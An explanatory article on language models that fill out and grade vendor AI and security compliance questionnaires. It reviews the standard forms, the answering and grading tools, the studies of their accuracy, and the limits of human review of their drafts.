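# Language models that fill out and grade AI compliance questionnaires

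## What compliance questionnaires are and why language models now handle them

A compliance questionnaire is a list of questions that an organization (the buyer) sends to a supplier (the vendor) before it buys software or hands over data. It can have anywhere from ten to nearly two thousand questions, covering security, privacy and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Most of the questions are about controls, which are specific safeguards the vendor says it operates, such as a quarterly review of who has access to customer records. A vendor that answers "yes" makes an attestation, a statement for others to rely on that a control exists or works.

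Buyers send vendors these questionnaires because a vendor's security weaknesses can harm them too. A university that keeps student records on a software company's servers suffers if intruders break in, and it usually can't inspect those servers itself. According to Lee (2025), in *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk*, buyers want to find out how much a new partnership would increase their exposure to attack and decide whether the extra risk is acceptable. Many also assess vendors because of regulation. In a survey of 154 professionals who do this work, reported in RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020* (2020), 62 percent gave regulatory compliance as the motive behind their programs. AI products bring additional risks, and Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, includes manipulation of the model,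 poisoning of its training data and disclosure of sensitive information among them.

### What the questions look like

Most questionnaires are spreadsheets with a question in each row, a cell for "yes" or "no", and a cell for explanation. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security standards, includes a typical security question in its *Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire v3.1 Detailed Changelog*: "Do you conduct network penetration tests of your cloud service infrastructure at least annually?" (In a penetration test, specialists try to break into the company's systems at its request.) The Alliance has a separate form for AI services, the AI-CAIQ. The example question in its *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" Commercial questionnaires contain similar items. In March 2026 ProcessUnity,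 which sells software for assessing vendors, scheduled a new AI section that includes the question "Is there a process in place to log all AI model versions", with documented and auditable changes.

A vendor can truthfully answer yes to all three and leave the buyer knowing little. The yearly penetration test may have found serious vulnerabilities. The log of model versions may record a change that made the model less safe. To get more information, the AI-CAIQ pairs its questions with the text of the control and a section where the vendor justifies the answer and supplies evidence. But the evidence is often another document. Risk Ledger, another commercial provider, instructs vendors to answer yes to its AI policy question if they have a documented policy, and to upload the policy as proof. The upload shows that the policy exists, but not whether anyone follows it.

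### The standard forms

The Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire dates from 2005 and did much to make the practice routine. Its publisher, the membership organization Shared Assessments, offers it in several lengths. Shared Assessments' *The 2025 Standardized Information Gathering Questionnaire (SIG)* lists 128 questions in the short version, 627 in the version for vendors that hold sensitive data, and 1,936 in the full set, which covers 21 areas of risk. The 2024 edition added AI as a risk area, as Prevalent, a software vendor in the field, noted at the time; Shared Assessments' *SA 2024 SIG Manager Product Revisions* (2024) lists it as "Domain R". The 2026 edition offers questions based on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organization, according to Mitratech's *SIG 2026*.

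In October 2010, the Cloud Security Alliance (2010) announced the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) for cloud services, a series of yes-or-no questions that each customer could adapt. The AI-CAIQ extends it to AI systems. The Alliance released version 1.0.2 in October 2025 and version 1.1 in June 2026. The current version has 320 questions, and Bregkou counts 247 controls in 18 domains in the framework it is based on. Organizations use the AI-CAIQ to assess themselves or their vendors, according to the Alliance's *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025).

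Universities in the United States have their own vendor questionnaire, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT). Leaders in higher education created it with EDUCAUSE, a higher education technology association, and two partner organizations, according to EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*. Version 4 added AI-specific questions, as Campus Technology's *Educause HECVAT Vendor Assessment Tool Gets an Upgrade* (2025) reported. SaltyCloud's *What Is the HECVAT?* dates that release to February 10, 2025, and counts 321 questions in the current version.

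In a 2020 survey by RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute, only about 17 percent of programs used an industry-standard form unchanged. The rest split evenly between those that had modified one and those that said they had written their own. A vendor with many customers therefore answers the same questions repeatedly, each time worded slightly differently, which largely explains why vendors wanted automation.

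### From a reply to a decision

The HECVAT shows in unusual detail how a buyer turns answers into a judgment. The volunteers who wrote the questions also set a compliant response and a weight, from minor to critical importance, for each one. The spreadsheet compares the vendor's answer with the compliant response and raises or lowers the score. A reviewer can override both settings and leave out whole categories, such as credit card handling when the university will not use that feature. Free-text answers count only after a reviewer has evaluated them. Many institutions read the score much like an academic grade, according to EDUCAUSE's *How to Use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*. When an answer differs from the compliant response, the reviewer reads the vendor's explanation and, if it is inadequate, sends the form back with notes. The reviewer can also mark certain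 questions as non-negotiable and look at those first. Written scoring criteria of this sort are usually called a rubric.

The review can end in a purchase, a purchase on condition that the vendor fixes certain gaps, or a refusal, though reviewers seldom have the power to refuse. *Answering "Dumb Security Questionnaires"* (2024), a post on the security blog ramimac.me, advises vendors that only a few questions can end a deal, that stopping a project with strong internal backing takes "immense political capital", and that in larger companies the person reading the answers probably cannot block the purchase directly.

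Buyers that require fixes as a condition of approval often let the vendor start work before the fixes are done, even though they have little leverage once the contract is signed. The most detailed recent figures come from ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026), for which the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveyed 1,465 practitioners on the buyers' side. Only 16 percent of organizations completed 90 percent or more of the required fixes before the vendor started work, and 18 percent completed none. Sixty-six percent cited a lack of resources as a reason for putting fixes off, and 46 percent cited an immediate business need for the vendor.

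### Levels of assurance

How reliable a "yes" is depends on who has checked it. The weakest form of assurance is self-assessment, in which the vendor attests to its own practices and no outsider examines the answers. This is the entry level of the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry. The Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* sets out that a vendor reaches Level 1 by submitting a completed CAIQ, or an AI-CAIQ for an AI service.

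An outside examination ranks higher. It may lead to a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, or to a SOC 2 report. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on whether a service company's controls are suitably designed and, in a Type II report, whether they worked over a period of months. Level 2 of the registry combines one of these with the questionnaire. For AI services, Level 2 also accepts certification under ISO/IEC 42001 and requires the vendor to submit its AI-CAIQ to Valid-AI-ted, the Alliance's automated scoring service.

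Buyers can easily read too much into the higher level. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so a certificate under it covers how a company organizes its AI work and gives little direct evidence of how a particular model behaves. A "yes" on the accompanying questionnaire also doesn't always mean that a control is complete. When the Alliance launched the AI version of Level 2 in November 2025, its guide, *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025), allowed vendors to answer "YES" for controls with minor gaps if they documented the gaps and set dates for closing them.

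Direct testing gives the best evidence of what a system does, because the examiner works with the system itself rather than a description of it. For ordinary software, that can mean a penetration test. For an AI system, it can mean sending the model prompts designed to extract confidential data and recording its responses. Such tests cost more and cover only the version and cases the examiner tried. Buyers have tended to rely on questionnaires and documents instead. In 2020, 84 percent of the programs that RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute surveyed used questionnaires, and 69 percent reviewed documents. About a third evaluated vendors on site, and most of those did so for fewer than one vendor in ten.

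### How far buyers trusted answers written by people

Before language models began handling compliance questionnaires, buyers were already approving answers that most of them did not believe. In the same 2020 survey, 34 percent of respondents said they believed vendors' answers, and 14 percent were highly confident that vendors met the requirements. Yet 81 percent of programs reported that at least three-quarters of their vendors passed with no exceptions. The level of suspicion was about the same however many questions a program used.

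These numbers are old and have weaknesses. The sample was small, and about two-thirds of it worked in financial services. Many respondents filled out the survey at workshops that RiskRecon hosted. RiskRecon sells security ratings, which compete with questionnaires, and according to its report, firms that use ratings and other methods are more confident than firms that rely on questionnaires alone. The main weakness is that the survey recorded opinions. Nobody checked vendors' questionnaire answers against their systems, so the survey gives no rate of false answers to compare with a language model's error rate.

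Lee, writing in 2025 for Vanta, a company that sells compliance software, also reports that 34 percent of professionals believe the answers. This exactly matches the 2020 figure, so it is probably the same number repeated and adds little evidence. Lee's more useful observation is that buyers often treat a vendor as secure simply because it completed and returned the form.

Some of the distrust comes from answers that are true but uninformative. The advice on ramimac.me is that vendors must act in good faith, but should also answer a question literally, without guessing at its intent, and look for a reading that lets them say yes. A vendor asked whether it has deadlines for patching serious flaws can truthfully answer "Yes, we have a policy for that" without giving the deadlines, so the buyer has to ask again to learn them. A fair comparison between human and machine answers should therefore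 consider how informative they are as well as how many are false.

### The workload, and who has handed it to language models

Questionnaires take both vendors and buyers a lot of time, though the figures come from companies with something to sell. Lee says that vendors spend 5 to 15 hours on each questionnaire and that larger companies may receive hundreds a month. At 5 hours each, a hundred a month would occupy about three people full time. Among buyers, ProcessUnity reports that 63 percent of organizations spend more than 40 hours of staff time on a single assessment, and 28 percent spend more than 160. It also reports that 61 percent assess more than 660 vendors a year, which at 40 hours each would take about thirteen full-time employees. Even so, organizations assess only 36 percent of their vendors on average, and 27 percent of vendors never reply.

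ProcessUnity's totals call for some caution. It reports an average of 951 vendors, while the median program in 2020 assessed about 50 a year with a staff of two. A few very large organizations can raise an average steeply, and the two surveys reached different people, so the gap does not show that the workload grew nineteenfold. Both surveys do show too few people for the number of forms. Much of the job is finding a passage in a policy document and restating it to fit a new question, or reading hundreds of such restatements and picking out the weak ones. Language models do this kind of work quickly and cheaply.

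The main figure on adoption also comes from ProcessUnity, which sells AI tools for vendor assessments. It reports that 44 percent of buyers' organizations use AI in these assessments (19 percent fully and 25 percent partially) and that another 37 percent plan to. Its survey question covered "AI tools" in general, so the 44 percent may include products that monitor vendors or sort alerts but never grade an answer. There appears to be no independent figure for buyers, and no published figure at all for the share of vendors that use language models to write their answers.

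Other signs that the practice has spread are anecdotal, but some come from people with no tool to sell. In October 2024 a writer on ramimac.me complained that the only progress in five years had been the use of language models to write questionnaires, answer them and assess the responses. By August 2026 universities were interested enough in machine review for EDUCAUSE to hold a webinar, *Using AI to Analyze and Evaluate the HECVAT* (2026). According to its announcement, some professionals see AI as a valuable tool, while others doubt its reliability.

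Language models can work on both sides of the same questionnaire. When a buyer sends one, the vendor's answering model, the language model that drafts its replies, writes them from company policies and earlier answers, and an employee may or may not read them closely. The buyer's grading model then scores the replies against a rubric and passes a summary to whoever approves the purchase. One company can supply both functions. VISO TRUST announced that its AI platform could complete SIG questionnaires from a company's existing documents and could also turn a completed SIG into a risk assessment "without requiring user intervention". The product under review is often an AI system itself, and Aguardic offers drafted answers specifically to questions about AI governance, with a confidence level for each. When the product is an AI system, one model writes claims about its safety and another judges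 them, and neither needs to interact with the system. If the review accepts a false answer, which is called a false acceptance, the buyer may rely on a safeguard that does not exist.

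## How a language model fills out a questionnaire, and where its answers go wrong

Tools that answer questionnaires generally use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in company documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The model's only information about the vendor comes from those documents and its training. One example is Assurance Assistant, which AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, launched in July 2026 to answer security and compliance questions about its own services (AWS, 2026). It accepts the CAIQ, the SIG and buyers' own spreadsheets.

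### From spreadsheet to submitted answer

The software must first find the cells that contain questions. Buyers lay out their forms differently, often with instructions and definitions on separate tabs, so AWS asks the user to select the tabs to process. The software then handles each question as a separate task, which lets it answer hundreds of questions quickly. But it can miss an instruction elsewhere on the form that applies to the question, such as "answer only for the product under review".

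The software then searches the company's documents for passages relevant to the question. It has already cut each document into short passages and converted each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way and picks the closest passages, typically five to twenty. AWS also matches the question to a list of its security controls before searching. The documents usually include policies, SOC 2 reports and questionnaires that the company has already completed. Reusing old answers saves a lot of work, but an error in one of them can reappear in every later form.

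The model receives the question, the passages and some instructions, and drafts an answer with a citation. Many tools add a confidence rating. UpGuard, which sells software for this work, advises vendors to use labels such as "Exact Match" and "Strong Match" to decide which answers a reviewer can accept quickly, because reading 300 answers at the same depth "defeats the point of automation". Vanta, a competitor, promises on its product page *Best security questionnaire automation software* that from 2026 its tool will automatically route questions that need human input.

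Finally, someone reviews the drafts and submits them. AWS's *Reviewing and exporting responses* advises users to check each response and its citations, but the software does not enforce this. It gives finished drafts the status "Auto-generated", has no separate status for answers that a person has checked, and lets the user download the whole questionnaire, with or without citations, as soon as the drafts are ready. AWS offers the tool to its customers' risk managers, so the user may well work for the buyer. In that case, the same person generates the vendor's answers and evaluates them for the buyer.

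*Towards Secure AI-Driven Security Assessment* (Ekeh, Antipenko and Matulevicius, 2026) reviewed nine research systems from 2025 that use language models for assessment. They covered most of the functions an assessment needs, but offered little support for security safeguards or for governing the system over its lifetime.

### Two early tests

Few tests of answering tools have been published, and the early ones give little evidence of whether the answers were true. Reza, Syed and colleagues (2024) built a tool called QuestSecure, described in *RAG for Effective Supply Chain Security Questionnaire Automation*. They loaded it with security guidelines and questionnaires from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and tried ten configurations using Llama 3 and Mistral, two openly available models. The configurations differed in passage length, search method and where the instructions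 appeared in the prompt.

The researchers scored the answers with METEOR, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, allowing for synonyms. The configuration they chose scored 0.139, compared with 0.114 for the baseline, though another configuration scored 0.149. Small differences in METEOR matter little here because answers that contradict each other, such as "We encrypt all backups" and "We do not encrypt all backups", can share almost every word.

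The chosen configuration scored 3.5 on faithfulness, meaning how well an answer sticks to its sources. The two others tested scored 2.35 and about 2.1. The scores came from another language model, a German version of Mistral. The paper does not state the scale and reports no scoring by people. The documents were general guidance rather than one company's records, so the test could not show whether QuestSecure would describe a particular company correctly.

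IBM's *Usage Governance Advisor* (Daly, Rooney and colleagues, 2024) is designed for organizations that must complete a risk questionnaire before deploying an AI system. The user describes the intended use in a few sentences, such as a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms. A language model then suggests answers to questions like "Does the context include personal information?" The system uses those answers to prompt a model to rate each risk as high, medium or low, so a wrong answer can lead to a wrong rating.

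The IBM researchers tested the suggestions against human-validated answers for 42 intended uses that a language model had invented. Given worked examples, the answering model got 81 percent of yes-or-no questions and 73 percent of multiple-choice questions right. Without the examples, it got 60 percent and 40 percent right. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose to about 91 percent when the system offered a short list of suggestions, but that appears to depend on the user picking the right one. This kind of test also doesn't check the user's description. If a developer forgets to mention that a chatbot stores transcripts, the suggestions will not account for them.

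### Accuracy in 2026

An answering model's main task is to read a company's documents and decide whether they include a given control. *ReCon* (Negi, Jain et al., 2026) tested this on three real sets of security policies. Certified auditors had already judged whether each set covered the 93 security controls detailed in the ISO/IEC 27002 standard. For each control, eight small models read the passages a search had ranked highest and returned a verdict of conformity or non-conformity, with a justification.

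The best model, an 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1, agreed with the auditors 80.65 percent of the time. That figure overstates the model's skill, because one of the three policy sets covered every control, and a program that always answered "conformity" would have agreed with the auditors 61 percent of the time across all three. The researchers therefore also reported balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on covered and uncovered controls, so that blind guessing gives 50 percent. Granite reached 75 percent on this measure, and four of the eight models stayed below 60. Granite's agreement with the auditors ranged from about 76 to 81 percent depending on the search method.

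Search is a separate weak point. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about the rulebooks of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial center. A standard model trained on legal text ranked the correct passage, out of 13,705, in its top ten only 26 percent of the time. Ordinary keyword search did so 68 percent of the time, and the researchers' own system, after three stages of adaptation, 77 percent. Even the adapted system therefore failed to give the answering model the correct passage in almost a quarter of cases. The researchers point out that rules in different chapters often have nearly identical wording but differ in scope or exemptions. Policies at a vendor with several similar products have the same problem.

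They also ran two models without giving them any documents. On a combined measure of support, contradiction and coverage of obligations, one model scored 0.657 without documents and 0.668 with them. The answers written without documents misstated obligations and cited nothing. These answers scored well partly because vague statements rarely contradict a specific rule. A vendor that chooses an answering tool by such a measure could end up with one that writes fluent but vague answers.

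The answering models with a reported size in these four studies were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Today's largest commercial models can't use a contract that is missing from the document store either, but they probably make fewer reading mistakes, so these error rates likely overstate those of the best current products.

### The kinds of wrong answer

The simplest problem is an outdated source. If a vendor moves its backups to a new hosting company but leaves the old backup policy in the document store, the model will accurately describe the old arrangement and cite the policy. AWS tells users that its responses reflect the documents available at the time of generation, so even a correct answer can become outdated before the buyer signs.

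Similar documents can lead the model to describe the wrong product or region. A vendor might store its payroll product's data in Germany and its scheduling product's data in the United States. The model may use the payroll policy to answer a question about where the scheduling product stores data, because the two policies differ by only a few words. AWS warns in its European documentation that its services and capabilities may vary by region.

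Models can also report a policy as a practice. If a policy requires managers to review access rights every quarter, a model can easily write "We review access rights every quarter," even if the last review was fourteen months ago. ReCon would count the policy as a success, because Negi and colleagues defined conformity as whether the documents cover a control, even if the control doesn't operate.

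Some answers leave out exceptions. A vendor that encrypts its main database but not the copy its analysts use should answer "partly", but many forms offer only yes or no, so the model must put the exception in the explanation. The exception may also be lost when the model reuses an old answer. The Cloud Security Alliance has allowed vendors to answer "YES" and document a minor gap. If a vendor did this and the model's search returns the "YES" without the note, the next buyer won't learn about the gap.

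A model can invent a control. In ReCon, the prompt contained the text of the ISO requirement alongside passages from the company's policy, and several models mistook the requirement for the policy. Google's Gemma 3n, for instance, reported that a policy covered data masking, which hides or replaces sensitive values, when the policy did not mention it. Negi and colleagues blame the prompt design as well as the models. A questionnaire can create the same conditions. The AI-CAIQ, for example, pairs its questions with the text of the control, which describes the ideal safeguard.

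Finally, two buyers can get different answers to the same question if they word it differently. One asks, "Do you delete customer data within 30 days of termination?" and the search finds a contract template that promises this. Another asks how long data remains after a contract ends, and the search finds a backup policy with a 90-day limit. Each buyer sees only one answer, so only the vendor could notice the conflict.

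### Why a genuine citation may not support the answer

AWS's *Glossary* defines a citation as a reference to a specific statement that supports the response, but models often cite real documents that do not fully support what they write. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical research questions, examined 4,649 citations to real papers and found that 37 percent supported the claim, 47 percent supported it in part, and 16 percent pointed to the wrong paper. Language models did the checking, and a second one put the share of wrong papers at 11 percent. A vendor's document store is far smaller than the biomedical literature, so these rates don't carry over directly. Still, partial support was the most common result, and a model filling out a yes-or-no form can easily report partial support as "yes".

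A model can answer from memory and add a citation afterward. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested this by altering the supplied passages so that none contained the answer a model remembered from training. Some models still gave the remembered answer and cited a passage for it. The cited passage did not contain that answer in any of 35 such cases. When a model did use the passages, the one it cited contained its answer 96.5 percent of the time.

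The researchers then tried to tell the two kinds of answer apart with software that tests whether a passage supports a claim, but it did no better than chance. They attribute this to the model picking a passage that agrees with what it has already written. On a questionnaire, a model might write that a vendor commissions penetration tests "annually" because most companies' policies contain that word, then cite the vendor's own testing policy, which gives no frequency. A reviewer who read the policy closely would catch this, but would not catch a wrong answer if the cited passage supports it and is out of date.

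### A worked example: does customer data train a model?

An invented company sells an AI assistant for answering customer support messages. In March 2025 it adopts a data policy that includes the sentence "We do not use customer data to train AI models." In June 2026 its engineers add a translation service from an outside supplier. The supplier's default terms let it use submitted text to "develop and improve" its services, which includes training its models, unless the client opts out in the account settings, and nobody at the company does. The purchasing team files the terms in a contract system that the questionnaire tool does not search, and nobody updates the policy.

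In September a hospital group sends a form with 320 questions. Question 212 is "Does customer data train any AI model, whether your own or a supplier's?" The tool searches for passages about customer data and training. It finds the 2025 policy and eleven earlier questionnaires in which the company answered no. The model drafts "No. We do not use customer data to train AI models," and cites section 4.2 of the policy. Because the draft repeats the earlier answers almost word for word, the tool gives it the highest confidence label. A member of the sales team opens the citation, finds the sentence in the policy and approves the answer.

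The draft answer matches a sentence in a real policy and cites the right section. But that sentence covers only the company's own practices, while the hospital also asked about suppliers, and the company wrote it before it began using the translation supplier. An accurate reply would have been: "We do not train models on customer data. Our translation supplier's terms allow it to do so unless we opt out, and we have not opted out." The company told the hospital that no such training takes place, but it does not know whether the supplier has trained on any messages.

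Adding the supplier's terms to the document store might not have fixed the answer. The phrase "develop and improve" in those terms has little in common with the wording of the question, and a dozen passages supporting "No" could easily rank above it. Even if the model retrieved the right passage, it would also need to know that the assistant uses this supplier and that nobody has changed the default setting. That setting is visible on the supplier's account page, which is why some checks take evidence from live systems instead of documents. The approved answer also goes into the store, where it becomes the twelfth precedent for "No".

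### How carefully people check the drafts

The standard reply to such errors is that a person reviews every draft, but this helps only to the extent that reviewers catch them. *W-RAG* (2026), for example, describes a system that writes business proposals from past proposals, contracts and compliance documents, and presents it as a drafting assistant rather than a fully autonomous system.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that human review catches many errors. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. In an audit of 50 AI drafts, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one that described procedures nobody had performed. Five of six physicians removed the false passage, and the least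 experienced one left it in. However, a clinician can usually compare a draft with the patient's record or their own memory of the visit, while the salesperson checking question 212 has only the old policy. The missing supplier is also an omission, a kind of error that *For the record* describes as especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognize that something is absent.

In the largest experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors, and the original table was on the same screen. Participants caught 82 percent of typos and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required applying the definitions in the instructions. Mistaking a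 policy for a practice is an error of this last kind, because the words match but the meaning is wrong. Security specialists would presumably do better than the participants, but they would seldom have the right document already open.

Participants rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones if they had to do the extra work of typing in the correct value for each figure they rejected. Their overall accuracy was no worse than that of the other participants (68 percent against 66), because they also raised fewer false alarms. On a compliance questionnaire, a missed error is more serious than a false alarm, because it goes to the buyer, while a false alarm takes up some of a colleague's time. Accepting the answer to question 212 takes one click, but rejecting it would mean finding the contract, asking the engineers about the account settings and writing a new explanation. Paying reviewers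 for accuracy may not help much, since a bonus for the top performers had no meaningful effect in the experiment.

Reviewers may miss more errors when a draft is well written. For *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems*, the software company Atlassian asked 903 office workers to evaluate a proposal with two fundamental flaws. The flaws were harder to spot when AI had polished the text. Citations don't necessarily prompt people to check, either. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even for the chatbot whose references drew the most attention, the students clicked on only about 12 percent of them. That study was tiny and used general-knowledge questions. People with a professional stake seem to be more careful, but not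 all of them are. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 75 researchers admitted citing AI-suggested papers they hadn't read.

Careful review also uses up the time that automation is supposed to save. Participants in the emissions experiment spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables. At that pace, reviewing 320 answers would take more than four hours, nearly as long as Lee's lowest estimate for a whole questionnaire. Vendors therefore want confidence labels so they know which answers to skim.

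The evidence for those labels is poor. In the two cases that Negi and colleagues examined closely, verdicts of non-conformity came with scores of 30 and verdicts of conformity with scores of 90 or 95, and one model gave 65 both when it was right and when it was wrong. They concluded that the score reflected the verdict rather than the model's certainty. Two cases are very few, but if the pattern is common, a reviewer who skims the high-scoring answers will skim the claims that a control exists, which are the ones buyers rely on. Labels such as "Exact Match" are weak for a different reason. They are based on similarity to earlier material, and the wrong answer to question 212 matched eleven earlier answers. Sending every question about suppliers to the person who manages their contracts, whatever its label, would be more likely to catch that error than asking a salesperson to read all 320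 answers.

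## How a language model grades the answers, and how its grades compare with experts'

The buyer's grading model scores the vendor's answers and recommends either approving the vendor or having a person review further. In the main published comparisons with human experts, models ranked answers roughly as the experts did, but several models gave clearly more favorable scores. Buyers usually act on a cutoff, so a lenient score can let a risky answer pass.

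### The buyer's process

A buyer first chooses questions that suit the vendor, typically from a bank it keeps, according to *Semantic Labeling for Third-Party Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (Nour Eldin, Sellami and colleagues, 2026). An online HR platform gets questions about privacy and access control, while a company that maintains hardware gets questions about physical access and insiders. Software can suggest questions by matching their meaning to a request, but it may pick the wrong kind. "Is there a documented access control policy?" and "Are user access rights reviewed periodically?" are both about access control, but only the second covers what the vendor does in practice. If most of the chosen questions are about policies, a vendor with good paperwork will score well no matter how strict the grader is.

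The grading model then reads each answer, along with any explanation and attachments, such as a SOC 2 report. It has no more access to the vendor's systems than the answering model had. For question 212 in the earlier example, the hospital group's grader would see a "No" and the policy the vendor cited, neither of which mentions the translation supplier. A human expert with the same two items wouldn't know about the supplier either. Agreement with experts therefore measures how well a model judges what the vendor wrote, and a model that matched the experts perfectly could still accept that false answer.

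The model scores the answer by comparing it with a rubric. A rubric for question 212 might give full marks only if the cited policy covers suppliers as well as the vendor. The cited policy does not cover suppliers, so a model that applied this rubric properly would mark the answer down, and the hospital might then ask about suppliers. Under a looser rubric that required only a "No" and a citation, the same answer would get full marks.

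*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gives some evidence, from exams, of how much the rubric matters. With a rubric, small, cheap models gave the same scores as the most expensive ones. Without it, scores rose and the models agreed less with one another. But nearly all of the rubric's effect came from the official exam answers it included. Security questions that call for free-text answers rarely have official answers, so the buyer has to spell out what a good answer would include.

 

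The software next combines the scores, for example as a weighted average. An average can hide a serious problem. If 17 answers have a risk rating of 1 out of 10 and one has a 9, the average is about 1.4. The HECVAT's non-negotiable questions guard against this. The buyer then applies its cutoff. Answers that fail it go to a person, and the rest may get no further attention.

### Mercari's deployment in 2024

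By late 2024, Mercari, a Japanese online marketplace, was using a language model in vendor reviews. Its security team used the model to research lower-risk services using the vendors' own websites, often without sending a questionnaire (Wray and Giroux, 2024, *LLMs at Work*).

An employee who wants to use a new service describes its purpose and the data it will handle. Software then asks OpenAI's GPT-4o a series of questions. GPT-4o searches the web, reads pages such as the vendor's privacy policy, and writes an answer to each question with a confidence score. A normal review has 32 basic questions, can grow to about 100 with follow-ups, and costs around $10 in model fees. GPT-4o then condenses the answers into an executive summary.

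People make the final decision, but in most cases they read only the summary. If many answers have low or zero confidence, the team sends the vendor a traditional questionnaire. If only a few do, it asks the vendor those questions directly. Together with other changes to the process, this cut the staff time for a review by about half.

Wray and Giroux do not compare the results with specialists' reviews, so it is unclear whether the faster process misses more risks. The confidence score doesn't show this either, because it mainly reflects whether the model found relevant information, and that information comes from the vendor. In a demonstration with an invented payment company, GPT-4o gave a confidence score of 100 percent for a list of certifications from the company's website. The detailed answer included the version of the card industry's security standard that the company complied with,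 3.2.1, but the summary left it out, so someone who read only the summary could not check whether that version was current.

Wray and Giroux accept that a website cannot prove that a vendor is secure, but they argue that the vendor's questionnaire answers would be no more trustworthy than its public claims. That seems fair when the answer is already on the website, but a buyer can also use a questionnaire to ask about weaknesses that a vendor would not advertise.

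### Fifty professionals and five models

*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, May 2026) contains the most direct comparison with security professionals. The researchers wrote 18 questions, one for each of the CIS Controls, a widely used list of safeguards from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. They also wrote a simulated business partner's answers to the questions. The answers were mostly positive with a few weaknesses, as real ones tend to be. In one, the partner praised its software inventory, then disclosed that it covered about 85 percent of the software and relied on manual updates.

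Fifty professionals and five models from 2025 rated each answer from 0 (low risk) to 10 (high risk). Each model rated the answers five times, and the researchers averaged the results. The professionals' mean rating was 3.60 and the models' was 1.94. Across the 18 questions, the models' average ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the professionals', where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. For single models, the correlation ranged from 0.63 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

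The table uses Pinto and colleagues' average ratings for each question to count the answers a buyer would send to a person if the cutoff were a rating of at least 3, or of at least 4. Pinto and colleagues did not set a cutoff themselves.

| Grader | Mean rating | Escalated at 3 or more | Escalated at 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 professionals (average) | 3.60 | 17 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 2.92 | 5 | 3 |
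| Llama 4 Scout | 1.87 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.73 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.69 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.50 | 2 | 0 |

With a cutoff of 3, the professionals would escalate nearly every answer to a person, based on their average grades, while three of the models would escalate only two answers each. The gap depends heavily on the cutoff, because most of the professionals' averages fall between 3 and 4. With a cutoff of 4, ChatGPT 5 would escalate as many answers as the professionals, though not exactly the same ones, and the other four models would each escalate one or none.

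The models and professionals differed most on the hardware inventory, which the partner described as comprehensive and covering about 98 percent of its assets. The professionals rated this answer 3.7 on average and the models 1.2. They also differed widely on antimalware software. The partner said the software ran on every device and that the company tested it quarterly, and disclosed no weakness, yet the professionals rated the answer 3.5, compared with the models' 1.3. One possible explanation is that the professionals allowed for the chance that the answer was untrue, while the models rated the situation it described. That would fit the 2020 survey in which only a third of respondents believed vendors' answers, but the study did not test this explanation.

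The study also cannot show whose ratings were closer to the truth. The partner was fictional, so it had no true level of risk, and the professionals may have been too suspicious. They also disagreed with one another enough that two buyers who relied on different professionals could get very different results. The standard deviation of their ratings was 2.44 points, larger than the 1.66-point gap between the two means. Senior and specialist staff gave a mean rating of 3.87, and the others gave 3.12. The instructions also didn't explain what a 3 or a 6 meant, so part of the 1.66-point gap may come from different uses of the scale.

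Some of the paper's general claims have exceptions in its tables. According to the text, people rated every question as riskier than the models did, but ChatGPT 5 gave higher ratings than the professionals for vulnerability management and staff training, and Gemini did so for the software inventory. All the models' differences from the less senior professionals are also described as statistically significant, but ChatGPT 5's p-value in the table is 0.319, which is far from significant.

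### Legal experts and the EU AI Act

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) compared models with legal experts on a task closer to AI compliance. They released the test in October 2025 and revised the paper in February 2026. The test consists of 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, with uses that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the excerpts, with instructions to make a third of them compliant and have the rest violate the Act in subtle ways. Each excerpt concerns one article of the Act, such as the one on human oversight.

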